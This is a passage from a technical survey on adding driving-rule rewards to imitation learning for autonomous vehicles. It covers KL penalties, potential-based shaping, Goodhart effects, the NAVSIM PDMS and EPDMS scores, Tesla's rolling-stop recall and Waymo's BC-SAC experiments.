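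With Wasserstein distance, the change is abrupt. Let d be the distance between hard and gentle braking. Each unit of probability shifted from hard to gentle braking raises the Wasserstein distance by d and lowers the expected penalty by r. If r is below d, the best policy brakes hard exactly 40% of the time, as the human does. If r is above d, it never brakes hard. This is an exception to the earlier argument that any small weight has an effect, because Wasserstein distance does not flatten out near its minimum. An imperfect critic will blur the jump in practice, but a designer who raises the penalty step by step may still see little change for a while and then a large change all at once.

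Unlike a prohibition, a penalty can treat one bad outcome as worse than another. Kuefler and colleagues point out that rewards can rank a collision as far worse than a hard brake, so a policy can brake hard to avoid a collision. If both are prohibited and another car cuts in so close that only a hard stop prevents a crash, no policy can satisfy the prohibition.

### Penalising distance from the human policy

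Designers can also let the rules supply the reward and use KL divergence to hold the policy near human driving. This arrangement suits reinforcement learning that starts from a policy already trained by imitation. For a single decision, training maximises

Σ q(a) R(a) − β Σ q(a) log(q(a) / p(a))

Here p(a) is the probability that a human driver takes action a, q(a) is the probability that the learned policy takes it, R(a) is the reward the rules assign to it, and β sets how strongly departures from the human policy are penalized.

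The probabilities must add up to 1, so at the best policy no shift of probability from one action to another can bring a gain. The derivative, R(a) − β log(q(a) / p(a)) − β, must then be the same for every action. Solving for q gives

q(a) ∝ p(a) × exp(R(a) / β)

The policy takes the human probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that depends on the reward, and rescales them to add up to 1.

In the two-action example, let R be −1 for hard braking and 0 for gentle braking. With β = 1, hard braking gets a weight of 0.4 × e⁻¹ = 0.147 and gentle braking keeps 0.6. The new rate of hard braking is 0.147 / 0.747, or about 20%. With β = 0.2, the factor is e⁻⁵ and the rate falls to about 0.4%. No finite penalty brings it to zero. Only the ratio of R to β matters, so doubling the penalty has the same effect as halving β, and readers need both values to judge how strict the training was.

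An action that people never take has p(a) = 0, so the policy never takes it either, whatever its reward. This should discourage strange tricks, such as repeatedly turning the wheel to slow down, as the InfoGAIL car did. It would also stop the policy from learning an emergency manoeuvre that the recordings lack. In practice, trained networks give most actions at least a tiny probability, which the exponential can make large. If an action has a human probability of one in a million and its reward exceeds that of the alternatives by 14β, the exponential multiplies its odds by about 1.2 million, and the policy will choose it more than half the time.

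Over a whole drive, the solution has the same form, but R(a) becomes the expected total of the rewards that follow the action, minus the later penalties for departing from human driving.

RAIL's trust region also limits KL divergence, but from the previous round's policy rather than from human driving, so many small updates can still take the policy far from the demonstrations.

### Added rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

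Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a class of added rewards that leave the optimal policy unchanged, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They were studying reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to help a policy learn faster. Badly chosen rewards can teach the policy the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the paper, recounts an experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but did not penalise it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on each lap.

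The remedy is to give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and to reward only changes in it. For a move from state s to state s′, the added reward is

F = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the potential is −2 for each metre between the car and the lane centre, and ignore discounting. A car that drifts out by a metre loses 2 at once, and when it comes back it regains 2. It gets immediate feedback on its steering, but it can't profit from going back and forth.

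Over a drive of N steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

Σ γᵗ [γ Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᴺ Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state between the first and the last is added when the car arrives and subtracted when it leaves. Both terms have the same discount, so they cancel. If the drive never ends and the potentials are bounded, the discount also shrinks the latest state's term toward zero. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends only on where the drive started. This shifts every policy's total from a given start by the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change.

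Reward shaping with a potential needs an extra condition when drives end. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) illustrates this with a choice between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With a discount factor of 0.95, the shaped rewards are 950 and 109.5, so the policy learns to choose the first state, even though its original reward is lower. To prevent this, the designer must set the potential to zero in whatever state a drive ends, even when it ends only because time ran out. The same state can keep its usual potential in drives that pass through it. If the final potential were not set to zero in a drive of 200 steps, like RAIL's, the term left over would be negligible at a discount factor of 0.95 per step, but at 0.99 it would be 13% of the final potential.

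In adversarial imitation, a potential-based term also shifts the policy's objective by a constant, whatever the critic's score, so the policy that best matches human driving stays the same. Such a term can't enforce a rule because it only affects how quickly the policy learns.

RAIL's penalties are not potential-based. Two drives can begin in the same state and end in the same state after the same number of steps, with the car braking hard in only one of them. Any potential-based term gives both drives the same total, because it depends only on the two end points and the number of steps. RAIL penalises only the drive with hard braking. Bhattacharyya and colleagues cite Ng and colleagues' paper when they introduce reward augmentation, but the paper's guarantee does not cover penalties like these, which are meant to change which drive scores best.

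The reward for staying on the road in InfoGAIL's turning and passing tests is a less obvious case. A constant reward of 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99 is potential-based as long as the drive continues, because it corresponds to a potential of −100 in every state. When a crash ends the drive, the potential must rise to zero, so a true potential-based term would add a reward of 100 at that step. InfoGAIL's reward leaves out this 100, which has the same effect as a penalty of 100 for crashing.

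A designer could combine the two kinds of reward. A potential that falls towards the road edge would give early warning, as RAIL's smooth penalty does, but the car would regain the lost reward when it moved away from the edge. The binary penalty for leaving the road could then remain as the only rule.

Ng and colleagues also show that, without knowing more about the task, a designer cannot be sure that an added reward outside this class will preserve the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by describing every change to a reward that preserves the best policies in a given task. For example, a penalty for something the best policy never does lowers only the scores of other policies. For the same reason, prohibiting entry to U does not make the policy less realistic if people never enter U.

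### Why a useful penalty can become harmful

RAIL's penalties are meant to change the policy, and up to a point the change may improve it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) explain why optimizing the same reward further can undo that improvement. Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In their terms, the written reward is a proxy for a true reward that nobody has written down exactly.

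They explain this geometrically. A policy's expected total reward is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of its occupancy measure times the reward. Each reward function therefore defines a direction in which training moves the occupancy measure. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, moving in the proxy's direction at first increases both. But the possible occupancy measures form a solid with flat faces, because traffic and vehicle dynamics limit what any policy can do. When training reaches a face, it has to continue along it, and the true reward may fall in this new direction.

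A made-up example shows this in two dimensions. Let x be a car's safety score and y a score for how normally it drives. The designer wants a high x + y but rewards only x, and the possible policies satisfy 2x + y ≤ 3. Training starts at x = 0 and y = 1, where the true score, x + y, is 1. At first x can rise without lowering y, for instance as the policy stops drifting off the road, and at x = 1 the true score is 2. After that, each gain in x lowers y by twice as much. Training continues to x = 1.5 and y = 0, where the true score has fallen to 1.5 even though the rewarded score rose throughout.

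Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small artificial problems, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. That figure counts any drop from the peak, however small, and does not measure how often driving rewards go wrong. Drops were less likely when the proxy pointed in nearly the same direction as the true reward.

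They also devised a rule that stops training early, when the proxy's gain relative to how far the occupancy measure has moved falls below a threshold. The threshold depends on the largest angle the designer thinks possible between the proxy and the true reward, and the rule's guarantee no longer holds if the designer underestimates that angle. The rule prevented the drop in every case, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the type and size of the problem.

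In reward augmentation, the imitation signal limits how far the policy moves towards the proxy, and a larger λ or a smaller β lets it move further. Suppose an imitation policy brakes hard on 5% of steps and people do so on 2%. Increasing the penalty brings the policy closer to human driving until the rate falls to 2%, then moves it further away. The effect of a penalty therefore depends on how the policy drives without it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues added their penalties to PS-GAIL because they wanted fewer hard stops. Kuefler and colleagues' single-car policy already braked hard too rarely, so the same penalty would have made it less realistic from the start.

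Kuefler and colleagues had earlier used hard braking to measure how often dangerous situations arose, because the replayed traffic in their simulator inflated the number of collisions. When training penalises hard braking, a low rate may mean either that the car seldom gets into danger or that it gets into danger and no longer brakes. RAIL's collisions fell along with its hard braking, which favours the first explanation.

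## Turning a driving rule into a reward term

To train a policy on a rule such as "stop at stop signs", a designer needs a formula that scores every step or every drive, and the choice of formula can change how the policy drives. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, wrote down the full rewards used in 10 studies of reinforcement learning for driving, asking the researchers for missing details. Those rewards had to teach most or all of the task, but a rule term added to imitation learning can take the same forms and fail in the same ways.

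### Penalties for single events

The simplest reward term subtracts a fixed amount when something bad happens. How large that penalty is depends on what else the policy can earn. In a 2019 reward function from Jianyu Chen's group, a car driving at 5 m/s earns almost 5 points every tenth of a second, and a collision subtracts 10. The explicit penalty for a crash therefore equals the reward for about 0.2 seconds of driving at that speed.

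A fixed penalty is also the same for a scrape at walking pace as for a crash at full speed. The LeTS-Drive system avoids this by setting the collision penalty to 1000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the car's speed in metres per second. The penalty is 1,500 points at 1 m/s and 100,500 at 10 m/s.

### Ramps and thresholds

A ramp, like those in RAIL's smooth version, starts charging the policy before it reaches the limit, so it also changes driving that breaks no rule. In a 2018 study of a racing game, Maximilian Jaritz's group rewarded

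v (cos α − d)

where v is the car's speed along the road, α is the angle between the car and the road, and d is the distance from the middle. This ramp begins at the centre line, so the car pays for using the rest of the track. Jaritz's group reported that it always tried to stay in the middle and that this kept it from driving the best racing line. They also tried replacing d with max(d − w/2, 0), where w is the width of the road, which charges nothing until the car passes the edge.

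A pass-or-fail threshold doesn't penalize legal driving, but it penalizes all violations equally. If the limit is 50 km/h, a policy gets the same penalty at 51 as at 90, so it gains nothing by slowing from 90 to 60. The threshold is also flat on both sides of the limit and provides no gradient. A planner that learns from a loss on its predicted path therefore needs a smoothed version.

### Weighted sums

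Most of the rewards that Knox and colleagues describe add several terms together. The creators of CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, used this one in 2017:

r = Δd + 0.05 Δv − 0.00002 Δc − 2 Δs − 2 Δo

Each Δ is the change since the previous step. Here d is the distance covered in metres, v is the speed in km/h, c is the collision damage on a scale from 0 to 1, and s and o are the shares of the car that overlap the sidewalk and the opposite lane.

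On that scale, the worst possible damage subtracts 0.00002 points, which the car earns by moving forward a fiftieth of a millimetre. A crash that stops a car from 30 km/h subtracts another 1.5 points through the speed term, but so does braking to a stop from that speed. The sidewalk term has a different fault, because it penalizes changes in overlap and so works like the potential-based rewards of Ng and colleagues. A car that mounts the sidewalk loses 2 points and gets them back when it leaves, so, ignoring discounting, it receives no penalty for the distance it drove there.

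Choosing weights is hard because the terms have different units, and there is no obvious exchange rate between metres of progress and damage. Knox and colleagues suggest converting everything to money. US government agencies already put a price on small changes in the risk of death, and in 2020 the Department of Transportation used $11.6 million per statistical life. Knox and colleagues also point out that adding the terms may be the wrong way to combine them, because if success means arriving without a collision, good progress should not make up for a crash.

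### Gates and the PDMS

A gate multiplies the rest of the score, so breaking a gated rule reduces the total to zero. The Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) has two gates. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced it with a benchmark of the same name:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 C) / 12

The policy sees one recorded moment and plans a path for the next four seconds. A log-replay simulator then drives the car along that path. The five sub-scores are:

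- **NC, no at-fault collision:** 0 for hitting a road user, 0.5 for hitting a static object, otherwise 1. Some collisions do not count, including certain ones where another vehicle runs into the car from behind.
- **DAC, drivable-area compliance:** 0 if the car leaves the drivable area, otherwise 1.
- **EP, progress:** the distance covered along the route, divided by the distance that a rule-based planner could safely cover, with a maximum of 1.
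- **TTC, time to collision:** 0 if, at any moment, holding speed and direction would lead to a collision within a set time, otherwise 1.
- **C, comfort:** 1 if acceleration and jerk (how quickly acceleration changes) stay within set limits, otherwise 0.

Of two invented plans, one is safe but covers only half the possible distance, and the other covers the full distance but puts a wheel slightly off the road.

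| Sub-score | Safe and slow | Fast and slightly off the road |
|---|---|---|
| NC | 1 | 1 |
| DAC | 1 | 0 |
| EP | 0.5 | 1 |
| TTC | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 |
| **PDMS** | **9.5/12 = 0.79** | **0** |

If drivable-area compliance were an ordinary term in the average, the fast plan would win whenever the compliance weight was below 2.5. The gate removes the need to choose that weight. The remaining weights seem to matter less, because the top three entries in the first NAVSIM competition would have kept their places with equal weights.

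With a gate, a plan that clips the kerb and a plan that drives into a river both score zero, so if all of a policy's plans fail, training does not favour the less serious failure.

A gate is also less strict than it looks when outcomes are uncertain. Training maximises the average score, so the gate acts like a finite penalty. Suppose the fast plan has probability p of leaving the road and scoring 0, and otherwise scores 1. Its average is 1 − p, which is higher than the slow plan's 0.79 as long as p is below 21%. A car that stays parked with a clear road ahead scores 7/12, or 0.58. A fast plan with a 40% chance of leaving the road or crashing within four seconds averages 0.60, so the PDMS still ranks it above staying parked.

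The order of averaging also matters because of the multiplication. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against applying the formula to sub-scores already averaged over a dataset. If one plan hits a car and another leaves the road, both score zero, so their average score is zero. Applying the formula to their average NC and DAC, which are 0.5 each, could give as much as 0.25.

*NAVSIM* acknowledges that the PDMS does not account for traffic lights or stop signs. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the PDMS also gives no weight to driving on the correct side of the road.

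### Priority orders and temporal logic

A rulebook ranks the rules instead of weighting them. A plan ranks above another if it does better on the most important rule, and the next rule matters only if the two plans tie. Some rulebooks leave certain rules unranked.

Exact ties are rare when a rule measures a continuous quantity. Suppose one plan passes a cyclist at 1.50 m and arrives in 10 minutes, and another passes at 1.51 m and arrives in 20. If clearance ranks above travel time, the second plan is chosen because it leaves one more centimetre. Designers can avoid this by treating small differences as ties, but that again requires a threshold.

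A strict order is also hard to use in reinforcement learning, which needs a single number as the reward. If a minute is worth one point, a weighted sum reproduces the cyclist example only if a metre of clearance is worth more than 1,000 points. If the clearance differed by only a millimetre, a metre would have to be worth more than 10,000 points, so no finite weight works in every case. Uncertainty causes the opposite problem to the one with gates, because if the first rule is to minimise the probability of a crash, a parked car will usually rank above any moving car.

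Temporal logic is useful for rules about the order and timing of events. A full stop at a stop sign could be written as

always ( crossing the line → at some time in the last 3 s, speed < 0.1 m/s )

In signal temporal logic, such a formula also gives a margin. "Always" takes the lowest margin over the drive, and "at some time" takes the highest margin in the window. The margin at the line is 0.1 m/s for a car that stops completely and −2.4 m/s for one whose lowest speed is 2.5 m/s.

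An ordinary reward for the current state and action cannot check this rule. A car moving at 2 m/s on the line may have just pulled away from a stop or may be rolling through, and the current state is the same in both cases. The designer has to add memory to the state, such as a flag for whether the car has stopped. The margin also depends only on the worst moment of the drive, so improving any other moment adds no reward. And a car can satisfy the formula without ever stopping at the line, as the rule requires, if it halts in a queue behind another car and follows it across the line two seconds later.

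### Ending the drive at a violation

Many simulators end a drive when the car crashes or leaves the road. Ending the drive acts as an implicit penalty if the later rewards would have been positive, as with InfoGAIL's survival reward, and as a bonus if they would have been negative. With a reward of −0.1 per step and a discount factor of 0.99, crashing can avoid up to 10 points of discounted negative reward, so it could still score better than driving on even with a collision penalty of 5.

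The simplest reward in Jaritz's racing study was the car's speed. It had no term for leaving the track, but doing so ended the run, and the loss of later rewards acted as the penalty.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed that adversarial imitation has the same bias built in. Let h be the critic's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair is human. Researchers use several formulas to turn h into a reward:

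| Reward | Sign | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − h) | never negative | gains by prolonging the drive |
| log h | never positive | gains by ending the drive early |
| log h − log(1 − h) | either | tends to end drives early at the start of training, when the critic easily spots its driving |

The first formula is the GAIL reward described earlier, with h in place of 1 − D. Kostrikov and colleagues show its effect with a small example. A demonstrator goes from A to B and then to the goal, where the run ends. A policy goes from A to B, back to A, to B again and only then to the goal. The best critic gives h = 0.5 for the move from A to B, since it makes up half of both the human's moves and the policy's. It gives h = 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for going back. Using natural logarithms and a discount factor of 0.99, the totals are

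direct route: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

detour: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The critic has correctly identified the backward move as not human, but the policy still gains from making it.

The bias can also make a method look better than it is. On a simulated hopping robot that needs to stay upright, Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the trained critic with one that always output 0.5. The policy had no information from the demonstrations, but it still reached about a third of the expert's score and beat behaviour cloning because it received a constant positive reward for staying upright. On a robot arm that had to reach a block quickly, the same positive reward formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

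They fix this by adding an end state that the run enters when it finishes and never leaves. The critic learns a score for this state from human and policy runs, as it does for any other state. If people's runs end at the goal and the policy's runs end in crashes, the critic still has to distinguish them by their last real steps, because the end state looks the same in both. With this change, the policy learned the arm task quickly.

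InfoGAIL and RAIL train their critics with the Wasserstein objective, so the sign of the critic's score is arbitrary. If all drives have the same length, adding a constant to every score leaves this objective unchanged. But that constant can determine whether a policy gains or loses reward by crashing early. InfoGAIL also gives a constant reward for each step survived, which favours staying alive if its weight is large enough.

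*DriveMLP* rewards the car at every step with a score between 0 and 1 for staying close to a recorded human path. It ends the drive with a fixed penalty if the car leaves the drivable area, overlaps another object or strays far from the recording. The paper describes these conditions as the limits within which imitation makes sense, rather than as preferences about driving. In training they still act as rules in the reward, since a car that leaves the road receives the penalty and loses the rewards from the rest of the drive.

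### Sanity checks for written rewards

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks for a reward, some of which a designer can make before any training. They applied the checks to 19 publications, including the 10 whose rewards they documented in full. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing one of the others is a warning.

| Check | What they found |
|---|---|
| Does the reward pay for a way of driving instead of an outcome? | 13 of 19 clearly did |
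| Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| How much risk does it accept? | All 9 accepted more than a drunk teenage driver poses |
| Has the policy found a loophole? | One case, the racing car that stayed in the middle |
| Is an outcome missing? | Passenger comfort is their example of something designers may leave out |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | A collision penalty and a repair-cost penalty would overlap |
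| Did the designers tune it by watching the trained policy? | All 8 groups that described their process did |
| Does the publication specify the whole problem? | 1 of 10 did |

The second check compares a drive in which the car stays parked with one in which it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. People would choose the first, but seven of the nine reward functions for which totals could be calculated gave the second a higher total, because the car accumulated so much reward before the crash.

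The third check adds a successful drive and asks how likely success must be before driving scores better than staying parked. One of the two rewards that passed the second check, from David Isele's group, covers crossing an intersection. It gives 1 point for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each fifth of a second. Waiting for the full 20 seconds costs 1 point. If a crossing takes 10 seconds, success is worth 0.5 and a crash halfway is worth −10.25. The break-even probability p then satisfies

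0.5p − 10.25(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 0.86. The reward favours crossing even if one attempt in seven ends in a crash. Across all nine rewards, the strictest would still accept a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-old Americans.

Such lenient penalties have a practical purpose. A policy crashes constantly early in training, and if the penalty is too large, reinforcement learning may produce a policy that never moves the car. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or raising the collision weight gradually during training until it reaches its true value.

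Reward augmentation makes the first of these easier, because imitation can supply the starting policy. The imitation signal also discourages a car from parking where people drive. A designer should apply these checks to the whole objective, because a rule term that looks far too harsh on its own may be reasonable when combined with a strong imitation signal. Checking the whole objective again requires knowing the scale of the critic's score.

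The first check, Knox and colleagues' advice to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", is also stricter than most designers of rule terms would like. RAIL's collision penalty passes, but its hard-braking penalty may not. Hard braking can hurt passengers, which is an outcome, but it is also sometimes the way to avoid a crash.

### Rules that people break

Some rules, such as speed limits and coming to a full stop, are easy to state, but drivers often break them. Even a formula that measures compliance with these rules perfectly can be the wrong reward term.

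As with hard braking, simulated traffic should break these rules about as often as people do. Suppose 60% of drivers on a road exceed the limit. If the simulated cars never do, the test will not show whether the vehicle under test can change lanes safely when someone approaches fast from behind. A speeding penalty would make every simulated driver more law-abiding and the test less realistic. The designer can leave the rule out and let the imitation signal set the rate, or penalise the difference between the simulated and human rates of speeding. The second option requires comparing many drives, because a rate cannot be measured from a single step.

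A vehicle on a public road has to obey the speed limit, so the same speeding penalty may be right there, but its size is still hard to choose. Knox and colleagues considered matching the penalty to the legal punishment a driver would face, but legal punishments take different forms, including fines, lost time and occasionally prison, and the rules differ by region.

In *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) take this second view and treat violations in the recordings as errors to correct. Their examples from the NAVSIM data include a driver in Singapore going the wrong way in the opposite lane and one in Las Vegas turning left against a traffic light. They selected the test scenes where the human driver scored below 80 out of 100 on an extended version of the PDMS. There, the drivers averaged 70.4 for obeying traffic lights and 46.2 for keeping to their lane. Starting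 from the human paths, the paper's reinforcement learning method raised these scores to 77.5 and 66.5. The overall score rose from 50.0 to 60.8, but consecutive plans became less consistent.

The same drivers had perfect scores for collisions and for staying on the road, but these scores are weak evidence of how people drive, because *NAVSIM* excluded every scene in which the human scored below 0.8, partly to remove labelling errors. Failing either gate of the PDMS limits the score to 0.5, so this filter removed every scene in which the human failed one. Running a red light did not affect the PDMS, so scenes in which the human ran one stayed in.

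### The human filter in EPDMS

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, use the extended score, EPDMS, in the second version of NAVSIM:

EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

The two new gates are driving-direction compliance (DDC), which penalises driving the wrong way, and traffic-light compliance (TLC). Lane keeping (LK) drops to zero if the car stays too far from the centre of its lane for too long, except at intersections. History comfort (HC) accounts for the car's recent motion, and extended comfort (EC) compares consecutive plans to detect sudden changes in acceleration or jerk.

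Before combining the sub-scores, the program passes each one through a human filter. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) writes it as

filtered sub-score = 1 if the human's sub-score is 0, otherwise the policy's sub-score

Suppose a truck blocks the lane and the recorded driver goes around it through the opposite lane. A policy that does the same gets a DDC of 0, and without the filter its whole score would be 0. With the filter, DDC counts as 1 and the policy can still get the maximum score. Cao and colleagues added the filter to handle reasonable manoeuvres like this and errors in the map or labels.

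The filter removes the penalty for any violation the human also committed, whether or not there was a good reason for it. If the human ran a red light, a policy that runs it too still gets a TLC of 1. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that this may hide real failures, because human driving is not always a standard for safety. A policy that waits at the same light also gets a TLC of 1, so the EPDMS does not reward a policy for matching the human rate of violations and is not a test of realism.

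Readers comparing published results therefore need to know how each group applied the filter. Cao and colleagues warn that switching it on or off can change the scores, and *DriveFuture* (2026) specifies that it uses a corrected official version that applies the filter consistently. The official test also has a second stage, in which the policy plans again from computer-generated views near where its first plan ended. The benchmark multiplies the two stages' scores, so a policy that scores 0.8 in both ends up with 0.64. These results are therefore not comparable with single-stage scores.

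### Tesla's rolling stops

Many drivers slow down at a stop sign without quite stopping. In October 2020, Tesla added this habit to its Full Self-Driving (Beta) software as a programmed function called "rolling stop". NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes it in detail. The car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 m/s), but only under seven conditions:

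1. The function was switched on in the car's settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function. After two meetings with NHTSA in January 2022, it still decided to recall 53,822 vehicles and disabled the function with a software update. The report lists the function as a defect because entering the intersection without stopping may increase the risk of a collision. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, responded that "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022).

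The recall shows that a common human habit can count as a safety defect in an automated car, even when the car takes precautions that many human drivers would not. A year later, NHTSA asked Tesla to file another recall of the same software, covering 362,758 vehicles. Fortune (2023) reported that the problems included incomplete stops and failures to follow speed limits.

Tesla's engineers wrote the rolling-stop function in the 2022 case deliberately, so the case is not evidence about imitation learning. A policy cloned from ordinary drivers could also learn to roll through stop signs, without any of the seven conditions that limited Tesla's function. Neither the PDMS nor the EPDMS would penalise this, because neither checks stop signs.

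## Balancing imitation and rule rewards in joint training

After writing a formula for a rule, a designer must still decide how much the rule counts relative to resemblance to human driving. Joint training applies the imitation objective and the rule reward to the policy at the same time, whereas other methods add the reward only after imitation has finished. Researchers have combined the two using a fixed weight, a constraint or separate gradients. From 2024, work on self-play started with a reward instead and added a small amount of human data.

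### BC-SAC: a fixed weight (2022)

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained a planner at Waymo on more than 100,000 miles of recorded driving in San Francisco. Their method, BC-SAC, adds behaviour cloning (BC) to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called Soft Actor-Critic (SAC). The policy maximises

E_π[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E_demo[log π(a | s)]

The first part of the objective is the expected discounted reward from the policy's own driving in a simulator. The second is the cloning objective, the log probability that the policy gives to the human's action in each recorded state. λ multiplies the imitation term instead of the rule term, so a larger λ means more imitation. The critic estimates future reward, and training pushes the policy towards actions with high estimates.

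The reward covers only collisions and leaving the road:

R_collision = min(d − 1, 0)

R_off-road = −1 − e, limited to values between −2 and 0

where d is the distance in metres to the nearest vehicle and e is the distance beyond the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. Both terms are ramps. A car half a metre from another vehicle scores −0.5 at each step, and a car touching it scores −1. The road term starts one metre inside the edge and reaches its limit one metre outside.

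Like RAIL's ramps, these penalties apply to some driving that breaks no rule. A car that passes a row of parked cars with a gap of 0.4 m loses 0.6 points per step. If the simulation runs at the recordings' rate of 15 steps per second, the car loses 18 points in two seconds before discounting, as much as it would for 18 steps of contact. Penalising the car before contact is still useful, because at that rate the discount factor of 0.92 per step reduces a penalty two seconds away to 8% of its size.

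The reward has no term for progress, traffic lights, lanes or comfort, all of which Lu and colleagues leave to imitation. Its maximum value is zero, and a stationary car with clear space around it scores zero at every step, so only the imitation signal gives the policy an incentive to move.

### What a cloning term permits

For a single decision, and leaving out SAC's entropy bonus, the objective becomes

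Σ q(a) R(a) + λ Σ p(a) log q(a)

where p is the human's probability of each action and q is the policy's. The KL penalty discussed earlier averages over the policy's actions, but this term averages over the human's. The difference affects what the policy learns.

In the earlier example, people brake hard 40% of the time and the rule gives hard braking a reward of −1. With λ = 1, the best rate of hard braking is about 23%, close to the 20% under the earlier penalty. With λ = 0.2, the best rate is 7%, compared with 0.4% under that penalty. The logarithm in the cloning term falls steeply as q approaches zero, so the term heavily penalizes dropping any action that people take.

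It gives much less protection against things people never do. Suppose that people always squeeze past a parked car, which scores −1, and that the policy could instead stop behind it, which scores 0. If x is the probability of stopping, training maximises

−(1 − x) + λ log(1 − x)

The maximum is at 1 − x = λ when λ is below 1. With λ = 0.2, the policy stops 80% of the time, although no human ever did. Under the earlier KL penalty, the policy would never stop.

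The cloning term also applies only in recorded states. Lu and colleagues present this as an advantage because imitation guides the policy where data is plentiful and the reward guides it where data is scarce. But once the policy leaves the recorded states, it gets no direct signal of how a person would drive.

### BC-SAC's results by difficulty

To find hard cases, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's planners would have a collision or near miss if it drove a ten-second recording again in simulation. They then compared BC-SAC with cloning, with training on reward alone, and with MGAIL, a form of adversarial imitation that calculates gradients through the simulator's vehicle model. All other road users repeated their recorded movements. The table gives the percentage of test segments with a collision or road departure, for policies trained on the hardest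 10% of the data. Progress is the distance the policy covered as a percentage of the distance the human drove.

| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Full test set | Progress, full test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 2.71 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.20 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| Reward alone (SAC) | 4.33 | 4.11 | 3.66 | 5.60 | 71.1 |
| BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 1.76 | 2.81 | 87.6 |

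On the hardest 1%, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 40% less often than training on reward alone. On the full test set, MGAIL failed slightly less often than BC-SAC, although the difference is about as large as the variation between the three training runs. The added reward therefore helped most in situations that the demonstrations cover poorly, as Lu and colleagues expected.

The choice of training data mattered about as much as the reward. Cloning failed on 9.74% of the hardest segments when trained on all the data and 5.79% when trained on the hardest tenth. Adding the reward when training on the hardest tenth lowered the rate to 2.59%.

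BC-SAC was safer but slower, covering 12% less distance than the human drivers, compared with 2% less for cloning. Slow driving is risky in log replay because the cars behind do not react. This may explain why BC-SAC failed more often on the full test set than on the hardest half. The two sets come from separate collections of recordings, so the comparison is rough. But when the policies trained on all the data, both pure imitation methods failed less often on the full set, as expected, while BC-SAC and reward alone still failed more often on it.

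Lu and colleagues' breakdown of 80 failures, 40 for each method, fits this explanation. In 15 of BC-SAC's failures and 6 of MGAIL's, a replayed road user hit the car because the car had departed from the recording. BC-SAC clipped another object while passing in 8 failures, compared with 16 for MGAIL, and left the road in 2, compared with 8. It collided after drifting into the wrong lane or merging badly in 7, compared with none for MGAIL. The reward penalised clipping objects and leaving the road, but it had no term for lanes.

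The evidence that BC-SAC still drove like a person is weaker. Lu and colleagues show that its acceleration and steering values were distributed similarly to human drivers', whereas training on reward alone produced more swerving and abrupt acceleration. However, a policy can use each steering angle as often as people do but at the wrong moments, and they do not report displacement error.

### Waymo's sweeps over rewards and weights

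Lu and colleagues varied one part of the objective at a time, using a tenth of the hard training data, and published the results as plots.

- **Reward shape:** The ramps led to fewer failures than a plain −1 for each collision or road departure.
- **Warning distance:** Starting the ramps a short distance before contact or the road edge helped.
- **Rule weights:** With the collision and road weights adding up to 2, a balanced split worked best.
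- **Imitation weight:** Failures were lowest at an intermediate value, and rose with either too much imitation or too little.
- **Progress reward:** A small reward for progress made the car cover much more distance with little loss of safety. A large one made the policy worse.

The last result suggests that much of the lost progress came from a gap in the reward rather than an unavoidable conflict between safety and human-like driving.

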